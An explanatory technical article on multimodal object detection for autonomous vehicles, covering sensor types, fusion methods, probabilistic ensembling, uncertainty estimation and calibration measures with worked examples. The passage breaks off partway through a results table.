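# Uncertainty in multimodal object detection for autonomous vehicles, and probabilistic ensembling

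## How vehicles detect objects with cameras, thermal cameras and lidar

Object detection means finding the objects in a sensor's data and naming the class of each one. In many autonomous vehicles, the software that predicts where a cyclist will go next and the software that decides whether to brake both start from a list of objects detected around the car.

Most driverless vehicles detect objects with several types of sensor, because darkness, weather and distance affect each type differently. Researchers call each type of sensor data a modality, and detection that uses more than one modality is called multimodal object detection. The sensors often give conflicting results. A thermal camera may register a pedestrian where the colour camera records only dark pavement, so the vehicle has to estimate how reliable each sensor is. The uncertainty of a detection is the doubt about whether the object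 is there, what it is, and exactly where its edges are. Probabilistic ensembling is one way to combine detections from several sensors, using the rules of probability.

Driverless taxis already use such systems every day. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, had driven more than 220 million miles by August 2026 and was running about 500,000 trips a week in 11 cities, according to Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026). Amazon's subsidiary Zoox had driven more than 3 million miles in four cities.

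### What a detector produces

A modern detector is usually a neural network. Annotators draw boxes around the objects in thousands of images, and the network learns to reproduce these boxes, which researchers call the ground truth. For each object it finds, the network outputs a detection, which consists of a box, a class label such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In a camera image, the box is a rectangle defined by four numbers (the two coordinates of its centre, its width and its height). In lidar data, it is usually a three-dimensional box standing on the road. Detections scored 0.8 are not necessarily right 80% of the time, although people often read the score as a probability.

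To decide whether a detection matches a real object, researchers measure how well the two boxes overlap. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area where the boxes overlap ÷ area the boxes cover together

Suppose the annotator's box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes overlap by 30 × 100 = 3,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.6. Camera benchmarks commonly accept a detection if its IoU with a real object exceeds 0.5, so this one passes. If the box were 20 pixels off, the IoU would be 0.33, and the pedestrian would count as missed and the box as a false alarm.

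Detectors also tend to output several detections for one object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. It keeps the highest-scoring detection, deletes every other detection that overlaps it by more than a set IoU, and repeats this with the remaining detections until none is left. For example, if three boxes have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and only the first two overlap, with an IoU above the threshold, NMS keeps the 0.9 and 0.6 boxes. If the 0.8 box belonged to a second person walking close beside the first, NMS has deleted that person's detection.

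### How researchers grade detectors

A detector can find more objects by reporting more doubtful ones, but it will also raise more false alarms. The standard measures therefore summarize performance across the whole range of score cut-offs instead of at a single one.

To compute average precision (AP), one sorts all the detections of a class in a test set from the highest score to the lowest. At each step down the list, one computes the precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of real objects found so far). AP is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. Suppose a test set contains two pedestrians, and the detector outputs a correct detection at 0.9, a false alarm at 0.8 and a correct detection at 0.7. Precision is 1 when the first pedestrian is found and 2/3 when the second is found, so AP is (1 + 2/3) ÷ 2, or about 0.83. The mean of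 AP over several classes is called mAP, though usage varies, and some papers also average over a range of IoU thresholds.

Pedestrian research prefers the log-average miss rate (LAMR), for which lower is better. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling*, the paper that introduced the method known as ProbEn, describe the usual recipe: take the share of pedestrians missed at nine fixed rates of false alarms, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from one per hundred images to one per image, and average them. A reduced version with three rates shows the idea. On 100 images with 50 pedestrians, a detector might find 30 of them if it may raise 1 false alarm in total, 40 if it may raise 10, and 45 if it may raise 100. The miss rates are 40%, 20% and 10%, and their plain average is about 23%. (Common evaluation code averages the logarithms, which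 here gives 20%.)

Both measures depend only on the order of the scores. If the scores in the AP example were 0.09, 0.08 and 0.07 instead of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, AP would still be 0.83. LAMR wouldn't change either, because the number of false alarms sets the cut-off. So a detector can rank first on a leaderboard even if its scores are meaningless as probabilities. That may do little harm when a vehicle uses a single detector, but when it merges the lists of two detectors, a false alarm that one scores at 0.85 outranks a real pedestrian that the other scores at 0.09. Chen and colleagues, who in some experiments merged their own detectors with ones released by other groups, found it "crucial to calibrate scores" first, which means making stated confidence match observed frequency.

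### What each sensor measures and where it fails

Much of the research on these sensors uses four public datasets:

- KAIST has 95,328 pairs of colour and thermal images for pedestrian detection, with day and night labels. A beam-splitter gave both cameras the same view.
- FLIR, from the thermal-camera maker of that name, has 10,228 pairs of colour and thermal images that do not line up, with ground-truth boxes for people, cars and bicycles on the thermal images only.
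- KITTI combines a forward camera view with a lidar of 64 beams.
- nuScenes has 1,000 driving scenes from six cameras around the car and a lidar of 32 beams.

A colour camera (RGB, for its red, green and blue channels) records the light that a scene reflects. It captures texture, lettering and the colour of traffic lights better than any other sensor on the car. It needs light, but glare from oncoming headlights can wash out objects in the shadows beside them. Waymo (2026) advertises a camera with enough dynamic range to handle that glare, and says that cameras on ordinary cars struggle with raindrops, road grime and ice.

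A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects emit, so it works in complete darkness. Chen and colleagues compared colour and thermal cameras on the KAIST pedestrian dataset, using a separate detector for each. By day, the colour detector had a log-average miss rate (LAMR, where lower is better) of 14.56% and the thermal detector 24.59%. At night, the colour detector's LAMR rose to 27.42% while the thermal detector's fell to 7.76%. Over the whole test set they were almost level, at 18.67% and 18.99%, so the overall figures don't show why it is useful to carry both cameras.

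Thermal cameras are worse at detecting objects that give off little heat. On FLIR, the thermal-only detector of Chen and colleagues reached an AP of 84% for people and 87% for cars but only 63% for bicycles. Bicycles are also by far the rarest class in the dataset, with 4,457 examples against 46,692 cars, so that gap alone is weak evidence. Stronger evidence is that giving the network the colour image too raised AP by about 7 points for bicycles but by less than 1 for people and cars. This fits the researchers' conjecture that a bicycle barely shows up in thermal images but does show up in colour. Hot weather causes a related problem, because on a day of 98 °F (37 °C) people are about as warm as their surroundings. A thermal camera then "may not even see human flesh very well", according to 4brad's *Zoox gets more different with thermal cameras*.

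Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a point cloud, a set of points in space that lie on the surfaces around the car. It does not need ambient light, and it measures distance directly, whereas a camera-based detector has to infer distance from the image. Because neighbouring beams spread apart at a fixed angle, the number of points that land on an object falls with the square of its distance. A pedestrian who returns 200 points at 10 metres returns about 8 at 50 metres, and smaller objects at that distance return even fewer.

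Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran one camera-only and one lidar-only detector over the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 real objects. The table gives the percentage of objects that each detector found. An object that both found counts in both columns.

| Distance | Camera detector | Lidar detector | Neither |
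|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 81.3 | 84.4 | 5.2 |
| 10 to 30 m | 57.5 | 69.0 | 19.7 |
| 30 to 50 m | 37.9 | 57.1 | 35.2 |
| Over 50 m | 22.9 | 37.9 | 58.3 |

The lidar detector found 84% of objects within 10 metres but only 38% beyond 50, while the camera detector fell further, from 81% to 23%. Object size also affected how much the camera added. Of all traffic cones, 16.8% were found only by the camera detector, compared with 2.9% of trucks, and cones were the only one of the five listed classes where it found more overall than the lidar detector. These figures apply to this particular pair of detectors, of which the lidar detector was the stronger. The test was also in three dimensions, so a camera detector that spotted a car but placed it several metres too near got no credit. Still, even with two sensors, more than half of the objects beyond 50 metres went undetected (last column).

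Fog and smoke also degrade lidar, because droplets and particles scatter its pulses. The evidence from driverless fleets is indirect. Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) rules out driverless operation in heavy fog, haze or smoke, in heavy rain and in snow, but does not attribute these limits to any one sensor. In July 2026, Zoox recalled the software on up to 105 robotaxis because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). The defect was in how the software handled smoke, and the vehicle has more types of sensor than most.

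### What driverless fleets carry in 2026

Waymo's current system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars (Waymo, 2024). Radar bounces radio waves off objects to measure their distance and speed. It works in almost any weather but gives less detail than lidar. The previous generation had 29 cameras and 5 lidars, according to Electrek. Waymo's published list of sensors includes no thermal camera.

Zoox vehicles carry lidars, radars, visual cameras and longwave-infrared (thermal) cameras, according to Amazon Science's *How Zoox vehicles find themselves in an ever changing world*. FLIR has confirmed that it supplies the thermal cameras. The Next Web (2026) still listed infrared sensors among the robotaxi's equipment in June 2026.

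Tesla relies on cameras alone. Its Cybercab has eight cameras and no lidar or radar, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reports that the company had earlier removed radar from its American-built Model 3 and Model Y cars, and that its chief executive, Elon Musk, has long objected to the cost of lidar. Tesla also believes that fusing several sensors adds complexity and does more harm than good, while Zoox believes that extra information is always valuable if the fusion is done right, according to 4brad.

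### Three places to combine the sensors

Early fusion combines the sensors' raw data. For example, a thermal image can serve as a fourth channel alongside red, green and blue, and one network then processes the four-channel image as it would an ordinary one.

Feature-level fusion, also called mid-fusion, gives each sensor its own branch of a network and merges the branches partway through, before the network produces any detections. BEVFusion, a widely used detector for camera and lidar, converts the data from both sensors into bird's-eye-view maps of the scene and merges them.

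Late fusion runs a separate detector on each sensor's data and combines the resulting detections. The simplest method pools the detections from, for example, a colour and a thermal detector, then applies non-maximum suppression (NMS) to keep only the most confident detection of each object.

In Chen and colleagues' tests on KAIST, early fusion gave a LAMR of 19.36%, no better than either camera alone, and feature-level fusion gave 14.48%. Both methods need training data in which the sensors recorded the same scene together, and such data are scarce. A late-fusion system can train each detector on whatever data exist for its sensor, but it must handle objects that only one detector reports, and it discards any information in the raw data that the detections don't include. Feature-level fusion has a drawback that matters more for safety. Learned weights determine how much the network relies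 on each sensor, and Cao and colleagues object that nobody can query those weights before the vehicle goes on the road.

All of these methods require matching data from one sensor with the corresponding data from another. This is harder on a car than in a laboratory. Amazon Science reports that shock, vibration and heat shift the sensors slightly in use, so Zoox's software has to keep correcting for the shifts.

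### Odds, logits and Bayes' rule

If two detectors report the same object with scores of 0.7 and 0.8, what should the combined score be? Probability theory has an answer, and it is easiest to follow in odds. An event with probability p has odds of p ÷ (1 − p), so a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Bayes' rule then reads:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before the sensor data come in. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the data are if the object is present than if it is absent. If one candidate region in ten contains a pedestrian, the prior odds are 1 to 9. If a pattern in the colour image is 18 times as probable with a pedestrian there as without, the likelihood ratio is 18. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, which is a posterior probability of 2/3.

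The logarithm of the odds is the logit:

logit = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and in reverse p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−logit))

Probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 have logits of 0, 2.2 and 4.6. Neural networks compute logits, which are unbounded, and turn them into scores only at the last step. With more than two classes, the network computes one logit per class. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, so that the scores add up to 1. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so under Bayes' rule the posterior's logit is the prior's logit plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

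A second sensor multiplies the odds by a second likelihood ratio. If the thermal image is 6 times as probable with a pedestrian there as without, the odds in the example rise from 2:1 to 12:1, a probability of 0.92. This step is valid only if the sensors are conditionally independent given the class, meaning that once we know whether a pedestrian is there, the colour image gives no further information about the thermal one. ProbEn uses the same multiplication and treats each detector's score as a correct probability. With even prior odds, two independent sensors that each justify a probability of 0.9 give combined odds of 81:1. A single overconfident detector that reports 0.99 when its evidence justifies only 0.9 gives odds of 99:1, higher than the two sensors combined.

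## What a detection can be uncertain about, and how one detector estimates it

A detector's confidence score covers only whether an object is present and what class it belongs to. A score of 0.8 for a cyclist reflects doubt about whether the object is instead a pedestrian pushing a pram, or whether anything is there. The cyclist may also be half a metre to the left of the box, which matters to a car about to overtake. An ordinary detector gives no margin of error for the box, so uncertainty about position, which researchers call spatial uncertainty, needs a separate estimate.

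The scene may also contain another cyclist whom the detector missed. Sometimes the network computed a candidate box for that cyclist, but the software discarded it because its score was too low. A lower cut-off would keep that box, but would also let through more false alarms. In other cases, the network computes no candidate box, so there is no score or margin of error that could warn the vehicle. The methods in this section estimate uncertainty only for objects that the detector reports, so warnings about missed objects need other evidence, such as data from a second sensor.

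### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

Researchers also divide uncertainty by its source. Data (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the sensor data, while model (epistemic) uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. More training examples reduce model uncertainty, but reducing data uncertainty requires a better sensor or a closer view of the object.

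Feng, Harakeh and colleagues (2020), in *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, derive both from one formula:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W) p(W | D) dW

Here x is the sensor data, y is the class or the box, D is the training set, and W is the network's weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. Many different settings of the weights fit the training set about equally well. The formula averages their predictions, and settings that fit better count for more. The term p(y | x, W) expresses data uncertainty, the doubt that remains even if we fix the weights. The term p(W | D) expresses model uncertainty, the range of settings that are still plausible after training. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so practical methods approximate it or estimate only one of its parts.

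When a pedestrian is in fog, the uncertainty is mostly data uncertainty, because the camera image loses contrast, the lidar receives fewer points from the person, and training cannot recover the lost information. If the training set contained only clear weather, there is also some model uncertainty, which training on foggy scenes would reduce.

A vehicle type absent from the training set is the standard example of model uncertainty. The review by Feng and colleagues mentions the motorized tricycle, which is common in Asian cities and very rare in Western Europe.

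A statue of a standing man can cause either data or model uncertainty, depending on the sensor. The statue and a living person may look almost the same in lidar data. This is data uncertainty, and adding a thermal camera might remove it. In a good colour image the difference is visible, so a camera detector that confuses the two was probably trained on too few statues, which is model uncertainty. A detector may also report the statue as a pedestrian with a score of 0.97, and then its output shows neither kind of uncertainty.

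When no sensor detects a person, such as someone standing behind a parked van, information is clearly missing, but there is no estimate of either kind of uncertainty.

In *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors*, Harakeh and Waslander (2021) estimate a single "predictive uncertainty" that covers both kinds of uncertainty.

### Variance outputs

The way to estimate spatial uncertainty with the least computation is to add outputs to the network. For each number that defines the box, such as the distance to its centre, the network then predicts a mean μ, which is its best estimate, and a variance σ², which measures how far off that estimate is likely to be. The square root of the variance, σ, is the standard deviation and has the same unit as the estimate. If the errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the true value lies within one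 standard deviation of the mean about 68% of the time.

Annotators supply the true box but no variances, so the network has to learn the variances from its own errors. The usual training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL). For one number with true value y, and leaving out a constant, it is:

L = (y − μ)² ÷ (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

The first term is the squared error divided by the predicted variance, so predicting a larger variance reduces the error's contribution to the loss. The second term grows with the variance, so the detector can't minimize the loss by predicting a large variance everywhere. For a given error, the loss is smallest when σ equals the size of the error.

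Suppose the box is 1 metre off. The loss is 0.5 if the network outputs a standard deviation of 1 metre, 47.7 if it outputs 0.1 metres, and 2.3 if it outputs 10 metres. The network cannot predict the error for each object, so it learns the typical error for objects that look alike. If boxes for distant, half-hidden cars are usually a metre off, the network learns to output a standard deviation of about a metre for such cars.

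The loss also changes how the network learns the boxes. Because it divides each squared error by the predicted variance, examples with high predicted variance have less influence on training. This can help when the data are noisy, since boxes that nobody could place accurately affect the network less. It can also do harm, because the network can reduce its loss on a difficult object by raising the variance instead of improving the box.

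Another problem is that, for the 1-metre error, NLL penalises a standard deviation that is ten times too small far more than one that is ten times too large, which encourages detectors to overestimate their uncertainty. Harakeh and Waslander tested the consequences with three common detectors on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. DETR predicts a fixed number of boxes at once, and during training its boxes are often matched to objects they barely overlap. With NLL, it predicted large variances even for accurate boxes, and its mAP was 37.1%. With the energy score, a different loss, its mAP was 40.0%, and the error in its predicted probabilities for box positions fell from 0.051 to 0.007. For Faster R-CNN, which trains on better-matched boxes, the choice of loss made almost no difference to mAP (37.1% and 37.3%).

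To compute the energy score, one draws many random boxes from the distribution that the network predicts:

energy score = mean distance from the drawn boxes to the true box − ½ × mean distance between pairs of drawn boxes

A distribution scores badly if it is very wide, because most of the drawn boxes land far from the true one, or if it is very narrow and in the wrong place, because there is little spread to subtract.

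NLL shows the same weakness in a detector that fuses camera and lidar. Rosén (2024), in *Uncertainty estimation in multi-modal 3D object detection*, added variance outputs to BEVFusion and trained it on driving data from the Swedish company Zenseact. The original detector had an mAP of 66.3%. With variance outputs, it reached 65.0% when trained with NLL and 66.4% with the energy score. In the lidar-only version, mAP fell further with NLL, from 62.8% to 58.7%, while the energy score gave 63.1%. All of the fusion detectors with variance outputs overestimated their uncertainty, and the one trained with NLL overestimated it the most.

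Variance outputs can describe things other than boxes. *ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) uses one to judge a network's internal features when a camera or lidar briefly stops sending data and the software fills the gap from earlier frames.

### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

A detector's variance output comes from a single setting of its weights. To estimate model uncertainty, one can run the detector on the same data with several settings of the weights and measure how much its predictions differ.

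Monte Carlo dropout gets these different settings from one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, so that the network does not come to rely on a few of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on and run the same image through the network several times, usually 10 to 50, with different units switched off each time.

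A deep ensemble is a group of detectors, often five, trained separately. They have the same design and training data, but each starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different order. These ensembles work on a single sensor's data, whereas ProbEn combines detectors for different sensors.

In both methods, the combined score is the average of the individual scores. To separate the two kinds of uncertainty, one can use entropy, a measure of how undecided a probability is. For two classes and a probability p, it is:

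H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and it reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, when p is 0.5. The entropy of the average score then splits into two parts:

total entropy = mean entropy of the members + mutual information

Researchers use the mean entropy, which is the average uncertainty of the members' individual predictions, as a measure of data uncertainty, and the mutual information, which measures how much those predictions disagree, as a measure of model uncertainty. The table shows these values for three ensembles that classify whether an object is a pedestrian.

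| Members' scores | Average score | Total entropy | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Half 0.05, half 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| All 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |

In the top row, every member is undecided, as might happen with a blurred shape in fog. In the middle row, each member is nearly certain, but half contradict the other half, as might happen with an object unlike anything in the training set. The average score is 0.5 in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

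The statue could fall in the bottom row. If every member has learned that upright human shapes are pedestrians, they all make the same mistake, and both measures stay low. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *CRUISE* that dropout and ensembles become unreliable in conditions that differ strongly from the training data, because they derive their uncertainty from that data's statistics.

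For boxes, one adds variances instead of entropies:

total variance = mean of the members' stated variances + variance of the members' means

Suppose two ensemble members place a car at 19 and 21 metres, each with a predicted variance of 0.25 m². The combined estimate is 20 metres. The variance of the two means is 1 m², so the total variance is 1.25 m², a standard deviation of about 1.1 metres. Most of this uncertainty comes from the disagreement between the members. If the detectors don't output variances, the total includes only the disagreement, and two members that predict nearly the same wrong box produce a variance near zero.

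Unlike classification, detection requires matching boxes across runs before averaging them. Each run produces its own list of boxes, and the software must work out which ones belong to the same object. It usually clusters boxes that lie close together, which may put two pedestrians walking side by side in one cluster. The averaged box then lies between them, and the software counts the distance between them as uncertainty about where a single pedestrian is.

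### Evidential outputs

Evidential deep learning tries to estimate model uncertainty in a single run. An ordinary classifier outputs one probability for each class. An evidential classifier outputs an amount of evidence for each class, which may be zero but not negative. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over the possible sets of class probabilities. With K classes and evidence e₁ to e_K, the standard formulas are:

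S = (e₁ + 1) + … + (e_K + 1)

probability of class k = (e_k + 1) ÷ S

uncertainty = K ÷ S

Suppose there are two classes, pedestrian and background. With no evidence for either, S is 2, both probabilities are 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. With 49 units of evidence for each, S is 100 and the uncertainty falls to 0.02, although both probabilities are still 0.5. In principle, the network can therefore distinguish an unfamiliar object from a familiar but ambiguous one without running several models.

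Boxes need a different distribution, which covers the plausible means and variances together. *Von Mises Based Uncertainty Quantification for Closely Spaced Automotive Radar Targets* (2026) describes the usual loss for training such numerical estimates, which is again a negative log-likelihood, plus a term that regulates the amount of evidence.

One objection to the standard evidential losses is specific to object detection, where almost all candidate regions in an image contain only background. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) reports that Durasov and colleagues found this imbalance makes a detector underconfident about real objects. This is a serious fault in a road vehicle because the few regions that contain objects are the ones that matter.

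A more basic problem is that training labels give the right class but not how much evidence the network should have for it. The estimated uncertainty therefore depends partly on how strongly the designer penalizes surplus evidence. Disagreement within an ensemble is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty, but it comes from real differences between trained networks.

### Whether the estimates separate the two kinds

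Feng, Rosenbaum and Dietmayer (2018) got encouraging results in an early test on driving data, described in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*. They built a lidar-based vehicle detector, trained it on 9,918 frames of KITTI and tested it on 2,010. They estimated data uncertainty with variance outputs and model uncertainty with 40 runs of Monte Carlo dropout.

The predicted variance of the boxes rose with distance (a correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship), as expected, since distant cars return fewer lidar points. Disagreement between dropout runs had almost no correlation with distance (−0.03) but was higher for inaccurate boxes. The researchers also noticed high disagreement about vans and trucks, which were rare in the training set, and about "ghost" objects that did not exist. They showed this in individual scenes but did not count how often it happened.

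Data uncertainty also depends on the sensor. In their review, Feng and colleagues compared the stated variances of a camera detector and a lidar detector for cars in KITTI:

| Correlation of box variance with | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| How much of the car is hidden | 0.49 | 0.13 |

After adjusting the variances for box size, the researchers found that the lidar detector's uncertainty grew mainly with distance, and the camera detector's mainly when something hid part of the car. The camera detector only had to draw a rectangle in the image, so the weaker link between its uncertainty and distance does not mean that it could judge how far away a car was.

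Later results suggest that the separation is less clear. In Rosén's experiments, a variance output, which should measure data uncertainty, also responded to unfamiliar objects. Rosén trained a detector on frames in which ordinary cars were the only large motor vehicles, then tested it on all frames. Its uncertainty about boxes was clearly higher in frames with trucks, buses and similar vehicles. Some of this gap may come from size, since errors in metres can be larger for a bus than for a car, and the experiment did not include a detector trained on buses for comparison. A detector trained only in Sweden was only slightly more uncertain on Italian roads.

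Harakeh and Waslander found the same tendency in photographs. Their detectors assigned the highest uncertainty to false detections in images that contained none of the object classes from training. A variance output can therefore reflect some unfamiliarity with the input even without an ensemble, so engineers cannot tell from a high variance alone whether they need a better sensor or more training data.

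Bad sensor data caused the highest uncertainty estimates. Of the 20 frames that Rosén's detector was most uncertain about, 18 had missing or badly degraded data from the main lidar. The detector was not specifically trained to recognize this fault.

### What the methods gain and cost

The 2018 lidar study also measured whether estimating uncertainty improved detection, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. At an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.5, the original detector scored 0.634. Adding variance outputs raised this to 0.651, while dropout on its own lowered it to 0.625 because switching off units weakens the network. With 40 dropout runs per scene, the system ran at only 0.3 frames per second on a graphics card of the time, so a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover 46 metres between detections.

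For a fairer comparison in their review, Feng and colleagues built every method on the same camera detector, RetinaNet, and trained it on about 70,000 driving images from the BDD100K dataset. Dropout used 10 runs, and the ensemble had five members. The table shows results on separate images from the same dataset. Box NLL measures how well the predicted distributions fit the true boxes, and lower is better. It was computed only for correct detections with an IoU above 0.7.

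| Method | mAP (%) | Box NLL | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 28.6 | none | 22.0 |
| Variance outputs | 28.5 | 15.3 | 15.0 |
| Variance outputs and dropout | 27.5 | 15.4 | 2.6 |
| Variance outputs and ensemble | 29.2 | 15.2 | 6.1 |
| Dropout without variance outputs | 28.1 | 2,806.5 | 2.5 |

The variance outputs did nearly all the work. Adding an ensemble to them improved the box NLL by less than 0.1 and mAP by 0.7 points, at less than half the speed. Dropout without variance outputs gave extremely poor box estimates, since a few similar boxes in a cluster can have almost no spread and still be wrong. Variance outputs did not help with classes, however: adding them to the class logits left the NLL for classification unchanged at 0.70. The researchers concluded that the gains from dropout and ensembles did not justify the computing cost. (They got a better box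 NLL, 13.1, by using the variances to merge overlapping boxes.)

They suggested that 70,000 training images had left little model uncertainty to find. This is plausible for test images from the same dataset, but it does not explain the results on Lyft's driving dataset. The mAP for cars and people fell from about 41% to 6% on these unfamiliar images, yet the ensemble was still no more accurate than the single detector with variance outputs, and its uncertainty estimates were not substantially better. The test did not include unfamiliar types of object, which is where disagreement between models should be most useful.

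The evidence from three-dimensional detection is even less favourable to dropout and ensembles. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tested a camera detector and a lidar detector on nuScenes, using six dropout runs and six ensemble members. The table's coverage error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the share of true positions that should fall within the stated margins and the share that do. It can reach 50 if the margins are always far too narrow.

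| Method | Camera mAP (%) | Camera coverage error | Lidar mAP (%) | Lidar coverage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance outputs | 38.3 | 4.4 | 54.5 | 4.7 |
| Dropout | 36.9 | 35.9 | 51.8 | 31.6 |
| Ensemble | 33.2 | 28.9 | 50.8 | 23.1 |

Both methods made the detectors less accurate and gave margins that were mostly too narrow. The researchers blame the clustering of boxes. In nuScenes, small objects such as traffic cones and barriers often stand close together, and the software merged neighbouring ones. Changing the clustering settings did not solve the problem, nor did using twelve runs instead of six.

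This is strong evidence against only one way of using ensembles. Beemelmanns and colleagues took the margins only from the spread of the clustered boxes, without adding the variance that each member could have predicted. In the older camera study, dropout with variance outputs did almost as well as variance outputs alone, which shows how much adding the variance matters.

Ensembles are still well regarded for tasks that need no clustering, such as semantic segmentation, where every pixel gets a class, so the members' answers line up automatically. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) calls them a gold standard. *VOLTA* (2026) reports that Valdenegro-Toro and Mori compared four methods, including dropout, and found ensembles best at separating data uncertainty from model uncertainty. Their comparison did not involve driving.

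Computing time remains an obstacle for dropout because it grows in proportion to the number of runs, which *GroupEnsemble* (2026) calls "often prohibitive" for driving. The paper proposes an ensemble that uses DETR's design and needs less computation. Separate ensemble members can run in parallel, but then the vehicle has to carry more computing hardware. Variance outputs add much less computing time on recent equipment than they did in the older RetinaNet study. In Rosén's tests, the camera-lidar detector took 135.4 milliseconds per frame without them and 135.8 with them.

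Beemelmanns and colleagues also tried calculating the variance from the object's distance, using a linear formula with separate settings for each class. On the camera detector, the formula's coverage error was 2.4 points, compared with 4.4 for the learned variances. However, they had fitted the formula on extra data from the same source as the test set. When they used those data to rescale the learned variances too, the learned variances' error fell to 1.7 points. When they corrupted the sensor data with effects such as snow and fog, the formula's error rose to 7.4 points, compared with 5.1 for the learned variances without rescaling. Distance explains much of a detector's typical error in normal conditions, but a formula based on distance alone gives a car 30 metres away the same variance in clear air and in fog.

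## Whether confidence scores mean what they say

A detector is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. Calibration differs from accuracy, because a detector can miss most of the objects in a scene and still have well-calibrated scores for the few it reports. It also differs from ranking, which average precision (AP) measures.

Suppose detectors A and B output the same 100 boxes in the same order but attach different scores to them:

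| Boxes | Share correct | Score from A | A's gap | Score from B | B's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0 |

Because the order is the same, so is the AP. But A is overconfident about 80 of its boxes and underconfident about the other 20, while B's scores are right in every group. Expected calibration error (ECE) combines the gaps into one number:

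ECE = sum over groups of (share of all detections in the group × gap between mean score and share correct)

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.15 for A and 0 for B. Real scores can take any value between 0 and 1, so researchers sort them into bins, often 10 to 25 of equal width, and treat each bin as a group.

*Beyond Classification* (2023) compares two common camera detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS. They had the same AP on medium-sized objects, but FCOS was better calibrated.

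A detector can have a low ECE even if its scores don't help separate correct boxes from incorrect ones. For example, a third detector, C, could score every box at 0.58, the overall share correct, and its ECE would be 0. To reward both calibration and the ability to separate boxes, researchers use proper scoring rules, which are penalties whose expected value is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 if the box is correct, 0 if not). For a box that has a 70% chance of being correct, the expected penalty is 0.21 at a score of 0.7 and 0.25 at a score of 0.9. Over all 100 boxes, B has a Brier score of 0.228, C 0.244 and A 0.253. The negative log-likelihood and the energy score, which are used to train variance outputs, are also proper scoring rules.

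### Why detection needs its own measures

A detector's box can be partly right, whereas an image classifier gives one answer per image, which is either right or wrong. An object that the detector misses also has no score.

*Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues, 2020) introduced detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), which adapts ECE by comparing each score with precision, the share of detections that are correct. D-ECE depends heavily on the intersection over union (IoU) that a detection needs to count as correct. On the COCO photographs, the D-ECE of Faster R-CNN was 19.2% at an IoU threshold of 0.6 and 32.5% at 0.75, for the same boxes and scores.

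The researchers also sorted detections by the position and size of their boxes, since errors in different parts of an image can cancel out in an overall average. For one detector, R-FCN, the error grew towards the edges of the image, where a pedestrian about to step into the road often first appears. For another, SSD, correcting the scores without regard to the box only reduced the error measured by box size from 11.4% to 10.7%, whereas a correction that accounted for size reduced it to 4.7%.

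No version of D-ECE accounts for missed objects. Its value also depends on how many low-scoring detections it includes. *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* (Oksuz et al., 2023) demonstrated this by adding dummy detections that had a score of 0 and matched no object. These detections were useless but perfectly calibrated, so the calibration error fell while AP did not change. If detector A in the example above output another 900 such boxes, its ECE would fall from 0.15 to 0.015.

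This makes some published results hard to interpret. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five camera detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table shows results for three of the detectors by day and at night.

| Detector | mAP, clear day (%) | mAP, night (%) | ECE, clear day | ECE, night |
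|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 31.7 | 0.021 | 0.014 |
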